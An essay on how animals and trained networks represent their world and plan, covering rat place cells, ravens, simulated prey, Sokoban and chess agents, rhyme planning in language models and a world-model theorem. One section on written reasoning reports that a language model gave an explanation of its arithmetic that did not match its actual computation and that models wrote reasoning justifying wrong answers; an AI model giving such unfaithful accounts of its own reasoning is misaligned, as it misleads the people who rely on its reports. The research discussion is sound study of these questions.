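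Spurrett uses "preferences" to mean representations of value like these, which rank possible actions according to the animal's needs and surroundings. To compare very different options, the animal needs a common scale. Calories would not be enough, because an animal may be short of water or time instead. These preferences don't have to represent goals or play a part in reasoning, so they are simpler than the ones Sterelny had in mind. Spurrett accepts that part of their disagreement may be about words, since drives that represented the strength of different needs would have much the same function.

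Some evidence for such representations comes from monkeys. In experiments by Platt and Glimcher, monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice as a reward. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the brain circuits that control eye movements varied with how much reward they could expect from each choice.

Spurrett also treats learning from reward as a sign of preferences, which would mean that bees, crabs and cephalopods have them. This evidence is less direct, because it depends on these animals learning roughly as computational models do, by comparing expected and received rewards.

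Representing values takes resources, however, and Spurrett predicts that selection will favour it only where the benefits outweigh the resources used. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods but switch between feeding and resting using a much simpler rule based on fixed priorities.

### Why agency needs both

Millikan distinguishes states that indicate how things are from states that direct behaviour. *Decoupled Representation* summarises the difference by saying that beliefs alone do not motivate and desires alone are blind. An animal that recognised a fruit tree but wanted nothing would have no reason to climb it, and a hungry animal that registered nothing about its surroundings would not know where to find fruit. Pursuing goals flexibly therefore requires both belief-like states and something that makes some outcomes or actions preferable to others.

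A belief-like state is flexible because it can help a person pursue many goals, while the flexibility of a goal-like state lies in the many actions it can lead to. Ward argues that a goal-like state counts as a representation only if it could bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner, for example, might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Ward denies that a nerve cell in the spinal cord represents a command when it makes a muscle contract, because it has only one way of doing so.

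A system needs information about its circumstances, such as whether the shop is open, to choose behaviour that will achieve its goal. Papineau's test for belief-like states requires an animal whose motivations can change. An experiment that changes only an animal's surroundings, or only its needs, may therefore miss part of what makes its behaviour flexible.

Spurrett notes that having a policy in reinforcement learning is close to having preferences in his sense, because a policy ranks the available actions. By this standard, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had something like preferences. But the coin tests do not show that these agents had decoupled representations, because the tests did not measure whether the agents could use information they had picked up about a level to pursue a different goal.

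### Things that are not there

A decoupled representation can still depend on something the animal is currently perceiving. The vervet may use its recognition of an eagle in several ways, but only while the eagle is in view. Ganson distinguishes decoupled representations from what the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls detached ones, which stand for things that are neither present nor recently encountered.

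Ward points out that "decoupled" has several meanings in this literature. Ganson uses it to mean independence from a particular stimulus, while Sterelny is mainly concerned with independence from a particular response. An animal might recognise an eagle from many angles and in different light, yet always respond by hiding. Its representation of the eagle would be independent of any one stimulus but still tied to one response.

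A state about something absent could also be limited to one response. For example, an animal might remember where it had buried food but be able to use that memory only for digging there. The memory would represent something the animal could not currently perceive, but it would not be decoupled in Sterelny's sense.

According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, comparative psychologists typically use "cognition" to mean that an animal has internal representations that can stand in for absent stimuli and that it can manipulate to solve a problem. An animal that uses a visible tree for both shade and food may pass Papineau's test without meeting this standard. To meet it, the animal would have to represent the tree while away from it and use that representation to work out what to do.

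## Planning without acting: the animal evidence

An animal that can represent a distant tree might use that ability for offline planning, working out the consequences of possible actions before performing any of them. It could compare two routes to the tree without walking either. Planning is especially useful when mistakes are dangerous, since an imagined encounter with a predator does no harm. But it is hard to show that an animal plans, because learning from past rewards can produce much the same behaviour.

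### Dennett's tower

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged creatures in a tower according to how they try out new behaviour. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions internally and discard the bad ones, which lets our ideas "die in our stead", as the philosopher Karl Popper put it. Gregorian creatures, at the top, use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

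Godfrey-Smith examined whether animals with the abilities of one floor of the tower also have those of the floor below. He added Humean creatures, which can learn by classical conditioning, between the Darwinian and Skinnerian ones. In the surveys he used, the animals that learn from reward are a subset of those capable of classical conditioning, so the lower floors do seem to form a tower. He thinks this is because classical conditioning needs simpler machinery. Strengthening the links between nerve cells that fire together is enough for a basic form of it, whereas learning from reward requires some way for an action's results to change later behaviour. Still, he sees no reason in principle why an animal could not learn from reward without being capable of classical conditioning.

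Above the Skinnerian floor, the tower becomes a branching network. Godfrey-Smith describes four abilities that might come next, in no fixed order:

- Abstraction. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to new sizes.
- Causal reasoning. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch may realise that it could shake the branch itself.
- Imitation. Even tortoises and stingrays, which have no notable social lives, can copy others.
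- Mapping. Rats and honeybees can find their way using internal maps of their surroundings.

He suggests that planning builds on one or more of these abilities, and that causal reasoning is a natural path to it. However, skill at solving problems does not guarantee causal reasoning. Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle modelled on the wind and the fruit. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but did not discover the new action needed to solve the puzzle, although two-year-old children did.

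Dennett sometimes counted an animal as Popperian if information from its environment affected which new behaviours it tried, a standard that fish would meet. Godfrey-Smith objects that an animal could meet it through classical conditioning alone. In his view, a Popperian creature must be able to work out what would happen if it performed an action. People can do this, and possibly some other mammals and birds.

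### Paths in a rat's brain

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular part of a familiar area. Researchers can estimate where the animal is by recording many of these cells at once, but sometimes the active cells are ones that normally fire in a different place.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 hippocampal cells at a time in four rats as they looked for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate appeared alternately in a "home" well, which stayed the same all day, and in a well the rats could not predict, so they had to search for every second reward but could return to the home well from memory. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home was a new combination of start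 and destination.

When the rats paused, their place cells often fired in quick succession, tracing a path across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster analysed 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat was away from the home well, the sequences ended at that well more often than anywhere else. The sequences also resembled the path the rat was about to take more closely than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences matched that path and represented the home well less strongly.

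These results are what we would expect if rats plan their routes, but they are correlations, and the sequences could reflect a choice that the rat had already made by some other means. According to the review *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a study that compared similar sequences with past and future behaviour found that they represented places that had previously offered a reward or that the animal had not visited recently, and that they did not predict its next choice. The review suggests that such sequences may protect old memories and improve later behaviour without determining what the animal does next. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* uses recordings from another task with home and away wells to test a related idea, that the sequences build a map which later guides the animal home.

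Stronger evidence comes from interfering with the hippocampus. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* describes rats waiting in a start box before they searched for food. Their hippocampal activity represented possible goals, especially the correct one on trials when they went on to choose it. Inhibiting the hippocampus before the rats set off caused errors in rats whose training required them to remember where the food was relative to the arena, but not in rats that had learned its position relative to their own bodies.

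However, animals do not always need the hippocampus to take a new route. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that they took new routes without it when the goal stayed in the same place. Pfeiffer and Foster's task was more demanding because they moved the home well every day.

### Representing a distant place on purpose

People can deliberately imagine being somewhere else. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats can do something similar. The rats ran on a treadmill to reach a series of visible goals in a virtual arena, while a computer learned which patterns of hippocampal activity corresponded to which locations.

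The researchers then disconnected the treadmill from the virtual arena. In one task, the rat moved to whatever location its hippocampal activity represented and earned a reward by reaching the goal. In the other, the rat stayed at the centre and its hippocampal activity moved an object, which had to touch the goal.

Three of the four rats succeeded in both tasks. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal in the first task, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, partly because the system added a few seconds. To check that the rats were not just moving at random, the researchers kept the same paths but shuffled the goals, which would have taken much longer to reach. Physical movement wasn't necessary, as the rats stayed still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the goal each time.

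In these tasks, the rats could represent a distant place for several seconds, far longer than the sequences that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded. Lai and colleagues found that success did not depend on brief bursts of activity like those sequences, and it is unclear whether rats can control the bursts. The goals were also visible, so the rats did not have to remember the goals' locations.

*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports a similar experiment without specific cues to a target location. Rats earned rewards when their hippocampal activity represented the target, which the researchers had chosen. They learned to produce this activity and changed it when the target changed. Their representations typically jumped to the target without tracing a route. Representing a distant place at will would be useful for planning, but neither experiment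 required the rats to compare the consequences of different actions.

### Ravens saving tools and tokens

Some birds store food for later, but this might be a specialised ability that they cannot apply to other problems. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*) therefore tested ravens on two tasks unlike anything they are known to do regularly in the wild. The birds used a stone to open a box containing food in one task, and exchanged a token for food with a person in the other.

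Five ravens took part, four in each task. After training, each bird chose from a tray that held the useful item and three useless objects, while it could not see the box or the person who would trade. It then had to keep the useful item until it could use it. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat at once.

| Choice on the tray | Delay | Stone | Token |
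|---|---|---|---|
| Useful item or useless objects | 15 minutes | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | 143 of 144 chosen; 78% of these exchanged |
| Useful item or useless objects | 17 hours | Chosen and used in 89% of trials | Chosen and exchanged in 96% of trials |
| The same, or a small piece of food | 15 minutes | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| The same, or a small piece of food | None | Chosen and used in every trial | Chosen and exchanged in every trial |

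Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens had not simply formed a habit during the tests, because they chose the useful item in all eight of their first trials. They also argue that the birds did not value the item just for itself, because how often they chose it over the small piece of food differed with and without a delay.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) showed that a model of learning from reward could produce much the same results. The model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. Each time one thing leads to another, the value of the first moves a fifth of the way toward the value of the second. In the model, the food in the box is worth 6 and the small piece of food is worth 2.

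In this example, the stone and the box both start with a value of zero, and we ignore the small penalty for acting. On the first training trial, the box leads to food, so its value rises to 1.2. On the second, the stone leads to the box, now worth 1.2, so the stone's value rises to 0.24. After eight trials, the stone is worth about 3, already more than the small piece of food. The ravens had 35 training trials with the token, and after that many the stone is worth almost 6. A simulated raven can therefore choose the right item in its first test without representing the future.

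Lind ran 500 simulated birds through the procedure. Like the real ravens, they did well at first, chose the useful item less often when food was also on the tray, and were almost perfect when there was no delay. Lind attributes the last result to every choice of the item leading directly to food when there was no delay. With a delay, a bird had to choose the item twice, once from the tray and again when it could use it, and only the second choice led directly to food. The simulated birds did worse than the real ones with the stone, perhaps because the real ravens had more experience of objects and experiments.

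Lind's results show only that the experiments cannot rule out that ravens learn this way. He recommends testing animals without rewarding them, so that they cannot learn during the test. Researchers could combine this with a change in the value of the outcome, as in the lever experiments with rats. For example, a raven might discover, with no stone present, that the box now contains something unpleasant. In Lind's model, the box would lose value but the stone would keep its old value until the bird took it to the box again. A raven that worked out the consequences would immediately stop choosing the stone.

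Passing that test would count against Lind's model, but the raven might still have learned only that the stone leads to a particular food. A harder test would use two tools that had earned equal rewards, so that past rewards gave the raven no reason to prefer either. A signal would indicate which box the raven would find the next day. The test would show planning only if the combination of tool, box and signal were new, since the raven could otherwise have learned which tool to take after each signal.

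Experiments on food storage have also produced mixed results. In an earlier study, western scrub jays stored food where they expected to have no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that Canada jays did not do the same. The two species might differ, or the original result might be less reliable than it seemed. Lind's model does not cover these experiments, because food-storing birds may have specialised inherited abilities.

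### Landscapes that reward planning

The experiments with rats and ravens test whether animals plan, not which environments make planning worthwhile. To study the second question, *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulates a prey animal that has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator, on average one and a half times as fast, chases it 75% of the time and moves at random otherwise.

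Some prey planned, using the same kind of search as AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Before each move, they simulated possible actions and the predator's responses, covering up to 5,000 future states. This let them look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least fourteen moves away. Other prey relied on habit. They chose a complete path that had previously brought planning prey to safety, favouring paths that had worked well, and followed it whatever the predator did.

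In an open landscape meant to resemble mid-water, prey could see between one and five cells ahead. When they could see farther, they survived more often and benefited more from simulating additional states. But prey that used habit did about as well as those that planned. The successful paths were simple and similar, mostly following the edges, so prey could reuse them without planning again.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. They measured clutter by entropy, which is

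−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the share of cells with obstacles. Entropy is 0 in an empty landscape and reaches 1 when half the cells are blocked. The table converts their three ranges into the approximate share of blocked cells.

| Landscape | Entropy | Cells blocked | Successful paths | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0–0.3 | 0–5% | Similar | No significant difference |
| Patchy | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Varied | Higher with planning |
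| Dense | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | Similar | No significant difference |

In patchy landscapes, prey had several ways to reach safety, and the best one depended on where the predator went. Prey that planned would hide behind obstacles or lure the predator away before heading for safety. Prey that relied on habit could not adjust when the predator did something unexpected. Dense landscapes offered too few options for planning to make much difference.

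Good vision was also necessary. When Mugan and MacIver limited sight to one, three or five cells in the landscapes with the most varied paths, prey that planned did no better than prey that relied on habit but had full vision. The planners often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes.

These results count against the simple claim that more complexity favours planning. Entropy measures how mixed the cells are, which is close to Godfrey-Smith's idea of complexity as heterogeneity. It was highest in the dense landscapes, where planning had no clear advantage. A measure based on how much the view varied from cell to cell was highest in the patchy landscapes, where planning had its greatest advantage. Planning helped when there were several good options, their value depended on what the predator did, and the prey could see the predator in time to respond.

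Even in patchy landscapes, prey did not need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver tested prey that used habit in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. Their survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned at every step.

### From water to land

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move from water to land, which began about 380 million years ago, may have favoured the evolution of planning. Animals can see about 100 times as far in air as in water. The researchers also compared the gaps between obstacles in their simulated landscapes with those in natural habitats. Planning had an advantage over habit in landscapes that resembled habitats on land, especially savanna, but not in those that resembled coral reefs, salt marshes or seabeds with patches of seagrass. This comparison is indirect, because they did not measure how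 far animals could see in the natural habitats.

The simulations probably overstate the advantage of planning. Prey that relied on habit could not respond to the predator after choosing a path, but a real animal might learn to turn left whenever a predator approached from the right. Such a habit would be flexible without planning. The prey that planned also had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, and their survival figures did not include the time and energy that planning takes. Mugan and MacIver note that computation grows exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead.

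A suitable environment may not be enough for planning to evolve. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but Mugan and MacIver report less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. They suggest that brain size and the faster nerve activity of warm-blooded animals may also matter.

*Environmental complexity modulates information processing and the balance between decision-making systems* (Mugan, Hoffman and Redish, 2024) reports that environmental complexity affects which decision-making systems the brain relies on. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han et al., 2025) compares mice with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The mice had to reach a reward while avoiding a robot that blasted them with air, in an arena with obstacles placed to encourage varied escape strategies. The mice assessed and avoided danger, while standard agents took more risks. The agents became more cautious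 when given two mechanisms that encouraged them to avoid risk.

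## Planning and world models inside trained networks

Neural networks are easier to study than a rat's brain. Researchers can record all of a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, and can change any of them while the network runs. Recordings from a rat's brain cover only a small share of its cells, and researchers cannot easily change the activity of chosen cells to see what the rat does next.

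### How to look for a plan

Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the network's later behaviour from its current activations. In a board game, a probe might predict the move after next. If its predictions are much more accurate with the activations than with the board alone, the network has probably already computed something about that move.

However, a network may not use the information that a probe finds. Some outputs are also easy to predict even if the network does not plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

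Researchers therefore change the activations as well. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a pattern of activity that stands for something else, such as a different move. If the behaviour changes to match, the altered activations help to cause it.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. The agent runs its network's three layers three times before each move.

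Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far more accurately from the agent's activations than from the board alone.

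These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets across the whole grid. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Its plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

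To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the longer one. The table shows how often the agent completed the level by the longer route, with results for random patterns of similar strength in brackets.

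| Layer changed | Agent walked the longer route | Agent pushed a box along the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another agent with the same design and found they could read its plans without probes. Certain groups of activations, which they call path channels, each correspond to one direction of movement. High activity at a square means the agent will push a box, or move, in that direction from there. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

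The weights that connect these channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of movement. They therefore contain part of a world model, an internal structure that a system can use to predict the result of an action in a given state. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, so another can form. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other.

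The agent's training reward included a small penalty for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. How the agent chooses plans internally therefore differs from what its training reward favoured, though the difference does little harm in this game.

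Sokoban strongly favours planning, because mistakes are often permanent and the whole board is visible. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Like KataGo, the chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looked ahead by itself. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

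In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead should already represent h4 as important when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

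Researchers found that one component of a chess-playing network often carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. A probe could identify the later square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the network also represents the opponent's moves, but patching did not establish that it uses this information.

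Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. They also chose difficult positions that the network solved, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would have chosen at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A network can therefore work out a good plan but act instead on a general preference that usually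 served it well in training.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line of poetry that ends with it, although it produces only one token at a time. When they gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit".

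The researchers approximated the model's computation with units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

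The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some features.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of this ability. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". The smallest version of the open model Qwen-3 that they tested always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight version usually chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely.

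The same models did little backward planning in rhyming couplets. Steering could change the rhyme, but the words the models then wrote before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes alone can be misleading. The study tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But patching those activations redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded up to 63% of the time. The others still relied on the last word of the first line, which remained available to them when they generated the rhyme.

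Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language training does little to encourage planning. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as its next input, so its mistake has no later consequences. Reinforcement learning on text the model has generated may favour planning more strongly, because a bad early choice can spoil the rest of the text. They did not test this explanation. Planning increased with size in the models they studied, so the most capable current models may plan more than these experiments suggest.

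### A theorem about world models

These experiments each cover a few networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain information about what its actions do.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the depth of a goal is the number of subgoals it contains. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called its failure rate.

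The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We give a robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: press the button ten times and have the door open at most r times, or press it ten times and have the door open more than r times. If the two options begin with different actions, the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen.

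When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, and when r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A perfect robot therefore changes its choice when r reaches 7, and from this we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error is no greater than

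√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, where P is 0.7, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible performance must still contain an accurate world model if it performs that well on very long goals. The model can be inaccurate about rare events, however, because a small absolute error can still be many times larger than a tiny probability.

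Depth matters because an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs much less information. To open the door with one press, the robot has to know only which button is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent optimal only for such immediate goals reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, which became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

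The theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. In principle, a robot with an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the assumptions. We could work out the door's probability from the table, but the robot would only look up its next action. The theorem also does not cover agents that see only part of their environment, as animals and most practical AI systems do.

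### How the theorem relates to the thesis

Both the theorem and the environmental complexity thesis connect flexible behaviour with information about the world. The theorem is about variation in the agent's goals, whereas the thesis is about variation in the environment. But goals help determine which states of the environment matter. A robot that only has to leave a house can ignore the kitchen, but it needs to know about the kitchen if it may also have to cook. Giving an agent more goals can therefore make the same house more complex for it. The theorem also requires fixed probabilities, much as Dewey required stable links between what an organism can observe and what affects it.

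The theorem is closer to Ashby's law than to Godfrey-Smith's historical claim. It states what an agent must contain if it succeeds, but not whether evolution or training will produce such an agent. Ashby and Roger Conant also proved a theorem that supposedly showed that every good regulator is a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. Their own theorem excludes that case because it applies only to agents that succeed at many different goals.

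Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could replace explanations of advanced cognition based on social life or uncertain food supplies. Even simple navigation tasks would require a world model if an animal had to succeed on its first attempt, perhaps because failure could be fatal. However, this could only explain how advanced cognition evolved if ancestral animals faced such tasks and succeeded at them.

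### Good predictions without a world model

A network can predict well in one task without learning the rules that govern what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a trained network has learned such rules by giving it a small amount of new information and examining how it extrapolates. If the network has learned a particular world model, its guesses should follow that model's rules.

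One test used a network trained on the orbits of planets. The network predicted orbits well, but it did not apply Newton's mechanics when it had to work out the forces acting on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should be able to use it for that task too.

In the board game Othello, the networks tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a network that groups them together can still predict a legal move while losing information about how the boards differ. Networks that did better on these tests also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

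These results are compatible with the theorem. Predicting the next move is an immediate task, and success at it does not show that a network could reach a wide range of distant goals. Chess and Sokoban networks have to choose moves that lead to good results later, so training is more likely to favour a model of consequences.

### Is written reasoning offline planning?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A model might list three ways to repair a program, reject two because they would break something else, and then carry out the third. Writing the list does not alter the program, so this is offline planning in the sense used for animals, except that it takes place partly in text. It resembles a person planning on paper, which Dennett would place on the top floor of his tower.

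The text a model writes may also let it solve problems it otherwise could not. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, but it can use what it has already written as input for the next step. The Sokoban agents similarly made better plans when they had extra time.

However, written reasoning counts as planning only if it affects what the model does, and a convincing explanation may have no effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its activations showed a different method: one pathway estimated the sum as roughly 92 while another computed the last digit, 5. *What's the plan?* (2026) discusses evidence that models pushed toward a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. In these cases, the model favoured the answer before it wrote the explanation.

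Researchers could test whether reasoning text serves as a plan by changing one step and checking whether the model's later actions change to match, as they did with the routes in Sokoban. The result might vary by task, since a model could write a justification for an easy sum but depend on the text to organise a long repair. A model that repeatedly runs a program and corrects the errors is also learning from the results of its actions, so not all of its success comes from planning ahead.

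### Are these representations decoupled?

Planning and decoupling are separate abilities. An inner state passes Sterelny's test if it draws on several cues and is not tied to any one response. It passes Papineau's test if it leads to different behaviour when the system's goals change.

The path channels in Sokoban do poorly on Sterelny's test, because each represents movement in a particular direction and helps cause that movement. Other channels represent where the targets are, and this information can guide many routes. But the agent always aims to get the boxes onto the targets, so researchers could not apply Papineau's test in these experiments. They could apply it by training an agent that sometimes has to keep boxes off the targets, then checking whether it uses the same representation of the targets for both aims.

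Language models offer better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum 4 + 5. These features normally make the model more likely to output 9, but when the problem is (4 + 5) × 3, they also contribute to the answer 27. Another addition feature contributes to the model's predictions in sums, tables of astronomical measurements and the dates of journal articles. These features seem to meet Sterelny's requirement, since they respond to varied inputs and are not tied to one output.

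Another of their experiments comes close to Papineau's test. The model was given a sentence to complete with the opposite of "small". When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model produced a synonym while still using its representation of "small", so the same information served two tasks. Whether this passes the test depends on whether a task set by a prompt counts as a motivational state in Papineau's sense. Such a task directs behaviour toward a particular result, as those states do, but it lasts only as long as the prompt calls for it.

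The agents in the theorem also choose different actions in the same state when their goals change. This matches the behaviour Papineau looks for, but the theorem does not identify an inner state that the agents use for all their goals.

More recent work suggests that language models can use some representations for many purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can describe, control and use in reasoning. Most of its processing is automatic and takes place outside this set. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a review on the website LessWrong, other researchers reproduced the main findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

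The review adds that well-practised behaviour may bypass these representations. Similarly, overtrained rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. A language model might use a representation flexibly when it reasons about a task, yet perform the same task by habit after enough training.

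## Social or ecological complexity: which predicts flexible behaviour?

Spider monkeys and howler monkeys both live in South American rainforests, in groups of about ten. Howler monkeys eat leaves, while spider monkeys search for ripe fruit in small parties. Spider monkeys have bigger brains (WGBH, *What gave some primates bigger brains?*, 2017). Biologists use comparisons like this to test whether flexible behaviour evolved mainly in response to other group members or to food and climate.

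### The two hypotheses

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, group living drove the evolution of cognition because animals benefit from tracking one another's relationships and anticipating what others will do. Nicholas Humphrey proposed an influential version in 1976. Robin Dunbar later tested the idea by comparing group size with the size of the neocortex, a brain region associated with memory, learning and processing information. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* reproduces his 1992 results, in which primates that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex's relative size showed no relationship with the percentage of fruit in the diet.

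The ecological intelligence hypothesis focuses on the difficulty of getting food. Fruit, for example, is concentrated in certain places and at certain times, and an animal often has to remove a protective skin to eat it. Some versions also focus on changeable climates.

Both hypotheses are compatible with the environmental complexity thesis, since other animals are part of an animal's environment. But Sterelny's idea of a hostile environment suggests why social life might be especially demanding. A rival in the same group may benefit from misleading a monkey, and can change its behaviour once the monkey learns to predict it, whereas a fruit tree does not hide its fruit once the monkey learns where to find it. The problem of predicting rivals therefore gets harder as the animals get better at solving it. Group members also cooperate, so an animal cannot just ignore their signals. However,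 predators and prey deceive one another too, so hostile environments are not only social.

### Fruit, leaves and group size

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after the researchers controlled for body size and relatedness. Group size, mating system and other measures of social life did not predict brain size.

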